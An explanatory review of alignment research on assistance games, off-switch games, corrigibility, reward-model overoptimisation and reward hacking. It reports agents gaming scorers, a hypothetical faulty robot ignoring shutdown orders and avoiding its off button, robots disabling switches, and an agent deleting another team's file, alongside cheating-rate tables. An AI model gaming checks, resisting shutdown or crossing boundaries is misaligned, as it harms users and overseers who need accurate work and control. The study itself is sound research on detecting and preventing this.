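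Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. In the glass example, leaving is worth 0 under both objectives and clearing has a worst case of −60, so a cautious robot leaves the glass. If we shift each objective so that clearing is worth 0 under both, leaving is worth −10 if the glass is finished with and 60 if it isn't. Leaving now has the lower worst case, so the same robot clears the glass. The shift doesn't change how either objective ranks the two actions, and it wouldn't affect a robot that averages over the objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the best was the average behaviour in the designer's own situations. They expect the right choice to vary from task to task.

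The method can't find a true reward that isn't among its candidates, and the experiments considered only weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to go back to the designer with questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that asks the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions whose answers would be most informative. The program did substantially better in test environments than inference from a single written reward.

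### A person who can teach

In an assistance game, the person and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that is fixed at the start and known only to the person. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities based on what the person does. It should use what it learns to help the person, not adopt the person's wants as its own. For example, a robot that sees its user make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the user.

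The 2016 paper that introduced this version of the game gives an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who thinks only about those two items makes two staples. The robot infers that θ is below a half, uses the average over that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot infers an even preference and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

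In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people simply do the task well, so it would misread someone who was trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steer a robot around a grid before it works alone. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that just collected the most reward.

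A robot learns little about what a person wants from an action that would make sense under either of two objectives. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that one such action can leave the robot uncertain even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose that carrying a plate is the only good move if the user wants the glass left, while carrying the plate or the glass is equally good if the user wants everything cleared. A robot that gives "leave the glass" a 20% probability and sees the user carry a plate should raise that to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The user could resolve the remaining uncertainty by telling the robot whether to leave the glass.

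### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A person who switches a robot off shows it that they dislike what it was about to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

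If U is the plan's unknown worth to the person, a rational person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is the amount by which waiting beats its next best option:

incentive = E[U if positive, otherwise 0] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, and it is above 0 whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. For the plan of clearing the glass, it is 0.8 × 10 − 0 = 8. The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and so does its tolerance for a user who gives the wrong answer:

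| Confidence that the glass is finished with | Act at once | Wait | Incentive to wait | User error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −4 | 8 | 8 | 40% |
| 99% | 9.3 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 5.7% |
| 99.9% | 9.93 | 9.99 | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the user is equally likely to err whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler assumption, that people make more mistakes when less depends on the answer. If the robot's estimate of U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

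incentive = σ² × (how strongly the person's permission depends on U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The first part is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the switch were pressed at random.

So deference ends once the robot is sure. Defenders of the approach reply that sometimes it should end. For example, a car driving a toddler to nursery is sure of what it ought to do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Making a robot always very unsure would make it defer more, but it couldn't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when they were exactly as unsure as the evidence warranted, and excess doubt did more damage when they had more actions to choose from.

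Several papers have since varied the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) treat the person's instructions as messages that may be costly to send. They again find that a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. They also extend the model to options that the person can't compare.

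In the most troubling variation, each side sees only part of the situation. Suppose the robot has watched the guest drive away, while the user still expects her back and would forbid the robot to take the glass. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting at once is worth 10, although the user is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason to disable its switch in such cases. A robot can always safely defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, but few supervisors are in that position. According to the paper, simple attempts to encourage deference can also backfire. The 2016 paper notes that a robot with another source of information might also disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

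### Sure of the wrong thing

A car carrying a toddler is right to be sure of what to do, but a robot can be just as sure because its designers gave it too few possible objectives. Suppose two glasses are on the table and the robot is uncertain only about whether the user likes or dislikes having glasses cleared. If the user likes it, the best plan is to clear both, and if the user dislikes it, the best plan is to clear neither. If the user says to clear one and leave the other, the robot treats the order as a mistake because the order isn't the best plan under any objective the robot can represent.

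*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which a person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the robot's model is correct, it can do better for an error-prone person than a robot that always obeys. In simulation, such a robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. A robot whose model lacked a feature the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

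Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features in a robot's model rather than too few. They also offer a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that picks whichever objective best fits its orders so far can be expected to nearly always follow the first order it gets. If it calculates that it should disobey that early, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey.

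Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, doubts that such precautions go far enough (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). In his game, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action scores 1, and a risky one scores 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward formula, so it computes +54 instead of −50. This robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but it can learn only the value of θ from the person's orders, and its formula favors the risky action in both cases. It therefore ignores every order, including an order to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the other games can raise it.

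If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This scores 0.9 points per game. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it will, and the losses return. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have got by carrying on, the robot is almost indifferent, so any tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so.

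People want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on the reward formula and the prior both being right. He would prefer a guarantee that rests on one small, verified piece of code. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey every order for a trial period, then check how well its model predicts those orders. That would catch some errors, but Carey replies that people still couldn't correct a robot that had an error its designers hadn't addressed.

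### Choosing which answer to hear

In an assistance game, nothing the robot does can change θ, the parameter that defines the human's objective. A designer can easily build an agent without this protection by letting the answer it receives set its objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become whatever a parent advises. The banker's objective gives the child 10 points for reaching some money, and the doctor's gives 1 point for reaching a stethoscope. Until the child asks a parent, it scores itself by an equal mixture of the two objectives. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and the father stands nearer than the mother.

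The experiment counts the mother's answer as the correct one. In the first two cases below, the agent already knows what both parents would say:

| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Its own score | Correct score | Score of an agent that always goes by the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
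| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The agent in the first row wastes steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because the easy objective counts toward its score only after it hears the answer. The agent in the second row avoids asking because the answer would replace a mixture of objectives that is easy to satisfy with a single objective that gives little reward.

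Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which objective it ends up with. Preventing this isn't quite enough. For example, a coin toss might decide both which colour an agent plays in a chess game and its objective, which is normally to win. If the agent can swap the two objectives before the toss, each remains equally likely, but the agent will always want its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, that the process be uninfluenceable, so that the agent's questions only reveal an objective already settled by facts outside its control.

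Their remedy is to define the objective by what would have happened without the agent. "Maximise the reward that I will write in this envelope in an hour" gives the agent a reason to write its own. "Maximise the reward that I would have written if I hadn't turned you on" doesn't, because a forged note is no evidence of what the user would have written. Armstrong and colleagues admit that if people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, it is almost certainly riggable, so people must sort out a great deal in advance to make it uninfluenceable.

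Assistance games arguably already have the stronger property, because θ, which represents what the user wants, exists before the robot does anything. If the robot expects a leading question to produce a "yes" whatever the user wants, it will learn nothing from the "yes", so it has no reason to ask the question that way. This argument assumes that the robot's model of how people answer is right and that the user's wants are fixed, but a robot that works in someone's house for years may change what that person wants.

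### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

Each of these defences needs a good model of the person, and for years nobody could solve assistance games large enough to test one properly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Even so, games in the earlier literature had fewer than twenty possible objectives.

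*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, taught the assistant to do almost nothing. An untrained assistant places mostly wrong blocks, so the rewards mainly teach it to stop building. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero with a network that has four outputs. The first two, a list of promising actions and a value, come from AlphaZero. The third gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the grid, which represents the assistant's belief about the objective.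 The fourth predicts the person's next action. The program then uses these predictions to search through possible futures.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. After ten minutes, people working alone had finished 80% of a house on average. A model that maximised reward had finished all of it, and one that only imitated the recordings had finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 75% and predicted people's actions well, so the researchers used it.

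They compared the result with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One acts when it is confident of what the person would do next, and the other was then also trained to imitate an expert human assistant:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
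| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

People rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. This behaviour follows from treating the person's action as evidence about the plan, and nobody had programmed it. The study didn't include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method is hard to apply to single moves in such a game.

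The Minecraft assistant can't speak, so the experiment shows that it can learn by watching but doesn't test whether it knows when to ask. Chat programs can ask, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that their usual training discourages it. Raters compare single replies, and a clarifying question looks less helpful than an attempt at an answer. In the glass example, a rater who judged only the robot's next move would see the interruption, a loss of 1, but miss the better decision that makes asking worth 7.

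One proposal is to train chat programs in an assistance game instead. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then be rewarded for asking questions that helped it complete the task. For a programming assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the person can't see, so the assistant would also be rewarded for fixing bugs the person hadn't noticed. The assistant would learn how often to ask questions from the model that plays the person. If that model didn't simulate impatience, the assistant would probably ask more questions than real users would tolerate.

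## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect evaluation

A robot usually ends by picking the option with the highest score, and that step introduces an error even when the scores are unbiased. Suppose the robot compares ten plans for clearing a table, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent random error from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, because the robot picks the plan with the highest error. With 1,000 plans, the highest estimate averages 3.24. Decision analysts call this tendency for the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated the optimizer's curse.

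Choosing by score still helps if the plans really differ. Suppose true worths and errors both follow bell curves centred on 0. For a plan with a given score,

expected true worth = score × variance of true worth ÷ (variance of true worth + variance of error)

If true worths and scoring errors both have a variance of 1, the best-looking of ten plans has an average score of 2.18 and an average true worth of 1.09. Correcting scores for expected error can also change which plan ranks first. If true worths have a variance of 1, a familiar plan that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected worth of 1.6, while an untried plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected worth of 0.75.

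Averaging four independent estimates of each plan halves the errors, which cuts the 1.54 to 0.77, but it doesn't reduce a systematic error. If the score leaves out whether a guest is coming back for her glass, recomputing the score won't correct the omission, and a robot that searches more plans is more likely to find one that scores higher because of it. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

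### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Researchers had often seen too much training against a reward model make results worse, but measuring this carefully would have taken too many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

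They optimised in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. To measure how far the language model had moved from where it began, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new behaviour. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd)

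Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the improvement fades. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

At d = 10, the language model is no better than it was at the start. The proxy score has kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone watching only that score would not notice the decline. These values of α and β are only illustrative. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. If β were 0.25 instead, the peak would come at d = 2, which best-of-n would reach with about 150 answers.

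For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d × (α − β ln d), which bends down more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to 0 when d is 12.2. Reinforcement learning also moves the language model much further for the same gain, so a designer can't assume that a distance that is safe with one method is safe with the other.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several, which is normally a reason to distrust a formula. But they chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat guessing, and repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger language model gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance.

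Gao and colleagues point out that random error that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall, because the expected gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Either the errors have a different shape or the proxy is systematically wrong. The experiment is also limited because the gold model isn't a person. Its scores were always consistent, and it was built in the same way as the proxies. The curves therefore show how one network's scores diverge from another's, and people's judgments might diverge from a proxy sooner.

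Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference pairs without a reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness of such training, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

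### Mild falls and severe ones

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose the robot again has ten minutes to divide between clearing the table and looking after the guest, but each minute with the guest is now worth 2 to the user and each minute of clearing is worth 1. The proxy swaps these values. The robot starts with two minutes on each task and follows the steepest route up the proxy.

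| Stage | Minutes clearing | Minutes with the guest | Proxy | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Spare time runs out | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy at its highest | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

As before, the user's score falls once the robot has used up its spare time. If we draw the two sets of values as arrows, the angle between them is 37°. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to take the largest angle the designer thinks possible between these arrows and add the angle between the proxy's arrow and the direction in which behaviour is changing. If the total is below 90°, the true score can't be falling. The total is 37° during the first stage and 108° during the second, so the rule stops the robot when the user's score is 14. The user's best outcome, ten minutes with the guest, would score 20. A rule that prevents any decline can thus stop the robot well short of the best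 outcome, and it requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a reference policy, which is some way of acting that the designer already trusts. If gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

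χ² (chi-squared) is the average squared relative change in how often each situation occurs. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward can mislead the agent only as far as the agent visits different situations. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the agent gets the same proxy gain by changing its behaviour so much that χ² is 25, the formula allows a loss of 1.25. A high correlation in ordinary situations is thus no protection once the agent leaves them.

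Rare, enormous errors are the most dangerous kind. Suppose an agent behaves as before except for a small share of the time, when it picks outcomes whose error exceeds t. Its KL divergence from its earlier behaviour may not exceed 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve and t is 10, the agent can pick such outcomes about 0.2% of the time, which raises its average score by 0.02. If the chance of an error above t is instead 1/t², the agent can pick outcomes with errors of a million 0.36% of the time, which raises its average score by 3,600. In this second case, larger values of t raise the score without limit, while the agent's behaviour hardly changes and the user gains nothing.

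Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also showed that if the errors have thin tails and are independent of true worth, a weaker penalty on divergence lets true worth keep rising. The reward models they tested seemed to have thin tails, but a reward based on money or website clicks could easily have thick ones.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

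The losses so far are modest. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when they become catastrophic. In their model, a designer writes down a proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The results don't cover training an agent to imitate people, which scores the agent's actions instead.

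Two reference points define a catastrophe, as in the same researchers' definition of catastrophic performance. The higher one here is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what the designer wants. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and does no harm. The lower reference point is the value of a very capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective, which is close to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

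Their first theorem sets a minimum on how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward for the agent to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold; lower point + half its standard deviation)

Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the stated probabilities of heads.

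In a simplified version of the model, each outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), and the standard deviation no longer appears. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and any given outcome is attainable in one environment in a thousand. Telling the agent about one safe outcome is little use, because that outcome will probably be unattainable. The agent will go down its list until it finds an attainable outcome, which takes about 1,000 entries. For the result to be safe half the time, the list needs at least 2.33 bits per entry, or 2,330 bits in all.

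Realistic numbers would be far larger. For a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, an outcome is everything the agent will ever observe, including test results and requests. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one such outcome could take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might have millions or billions of entries. A designer can usually patch a particular failure after finding it, but nobody can list all the failures in advance. For example, an agent rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and the designer could then forbid that.

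A critic could question several of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that breaking one plate is bad learns nothing about breaking two. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward. The formula then uses the attainability of the group that is easiest to reach, which they argue is no higher than that of a single outcome if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. This step looks doubtful, because a robot can almost always bring about some ordinary evening, even though it could not reproduce one exact evening down to the last crumb. If "an ordinary evening" is a single group, attainability is close to 1, and the theorem may require only a few bits.

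The theorem also treats what people want as independent of what is possible, although the world people live in shapes what they want. It assumes that the agent gets no further information about the designer's wants once it starts learning about its environment, so the agent can't ask questions and the designer can't correct it. It also assumes full optimisation. According to Marklund and colleagues, today's systems usually stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, so they don't explicitly maximise an objective. Whether they behave as if they were maximising one is an open question.

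The paper's last theorem is more encouraging. It has the agent trade the proxy against the KL divergence from harmless, uninformed behaviour:

maximise λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence

Here λ (lambda) is the strength of optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a λ above 0 that beat the uninformed policy, provided that some uninformed policies really are better than others. Suppose a robot chooses among a million ordinary plans and one that exploits a flaw. Half the ordinary plans are sloppy (proxy 0, true worth 0.4) and half are careful (proxy 1, true worth 0.6). The exploit has a proxy score of 10 and a true worth of −1. Without optimisation, the robot picks a plan at random. With it, each plan's probability is multiplied by e^(λ × proxy) and then rescaled:

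| Strength λ | Chance of the exploit | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.29 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

A weak optimiser mostly shifts from sloppy plans to careful ones because there are so many careful plans, whereas a strong optimiser finds the exploit. The theorem guarantees that a useful λ exists, but the designer still has to find it, and in this example the useful range ends abruptly.

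### Cheating by deployed agents

Language-model agents exploit flawed scoring in practice. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them, so a better description of what users want would not have fixed the problem.

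The newest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

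Gray Swan's page gives four of these rates. The others come from Faisal and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
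| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and they occur within one company's models as well as between companies. Anthropic's rate fell between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which suggests that newer models need not cheat more. We can't tell from the table whether developers removed the tendency to cheat or models got better at recognising tests. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

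Low rates of cheating can add up over long tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studies this by linking tasks into chains that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of cheating at each of 50 stages, it would cheat at least once in 39% of chains.

Agents also learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. The cheating rate of agents working alone may therefore poorly predict how often the same agents cheat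 in a team.

How often this happens to ordinary users is much less clear. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 217, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. The collection can't give a rate per task, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

### Staying close and stopping early

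The most common remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that this helped no more than stopping training sooner. At any given distance from the reference policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend on the training algorithm's settings.

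Stopping early is simpler, and stopping somewhat before or after the peak loses little. On the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, stopping at a distance of 3 or 7 instead of 5 gives 2.1 instead of 2.5. But someone has to know roughly where the peak is, which requires occasional checks against something better than the proxy, such as careful human judgment. The decline can also be steeper than this, as the table of a million plans shows.

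A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation differently. It ranks the plans that a reference policy might produce by their proxy score, then picks at random from the top share q. With q at 1%, the robot with a million ordinary plans picks the exploit once in 10,000 times and a careful plan otherwise, for an average true worth of 0.60, which is higher than in any row of the table. The penalty method multiplies a plan's weight by a factor proportional to e^(λ × proxy), so one plan with a very high score can outweigh all the others. The quantiliser uses only the ranking, so the exploit is equally likely to be picked whether it scores 10 or 10 million.

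A quantiliser makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. (Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.) If the reference policy breaks a plate on one evening in 10,000, the 1% quantiliser breaks one on at most one evening in 100. The designer therefore needs a reference policy that rarely does harm and sometimes does well. The guarantee weakens quickly if the robot quantilises each step instead of whole plans. Choosing from the top 10% at each of 20 steps can make a sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely.

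### Several evaluators instead of one

A designer can train several reward models and distrust any option on which they disagree. Suppose five models all score a familiar plan at 3, but score an unusual one at 9, 8, 7, 1 and 0. The unusual plan has the higher average, 5. A pessimistic agent that uses the lowest score, or subtracts one standard deviation from the average, prefers the familiar plan.

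In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this in a setting like Gao and colleagues' and found that pessimism practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in their final training.

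*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees, or when the people giving the rewards do. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grids and simulated robot tasks, with three simulated annotators in place of people. The method assumes that the proxy's error is large only where there is disagreement, which excludes the hardest cases. For example, if the training of all five networks left out the guest's glass, they will all rate taking it as the right action for the robot.

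### Repairing the evaluator

These remedies all limit how far an agent can exploit a flaw, but they leave the flaw in place. Removing it is better where a developer can find it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past cases into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them before anyone relies on the scores. Such flaws also matter when measuring what a model can do, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in their own tasks, as developers already do in training.

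A developer can also check for cheating separately from the score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at catching unambiguous cheating, and tests hidden from the agents added very little. As with other judges, using that model's verdict as a reward could teach agents to exploit its mistakes.

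Catching a cheat also doesn't undo its effect on other agents. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A developer who repairs a scorer may therefore also need to remove the rejected work from the record that other agents read.
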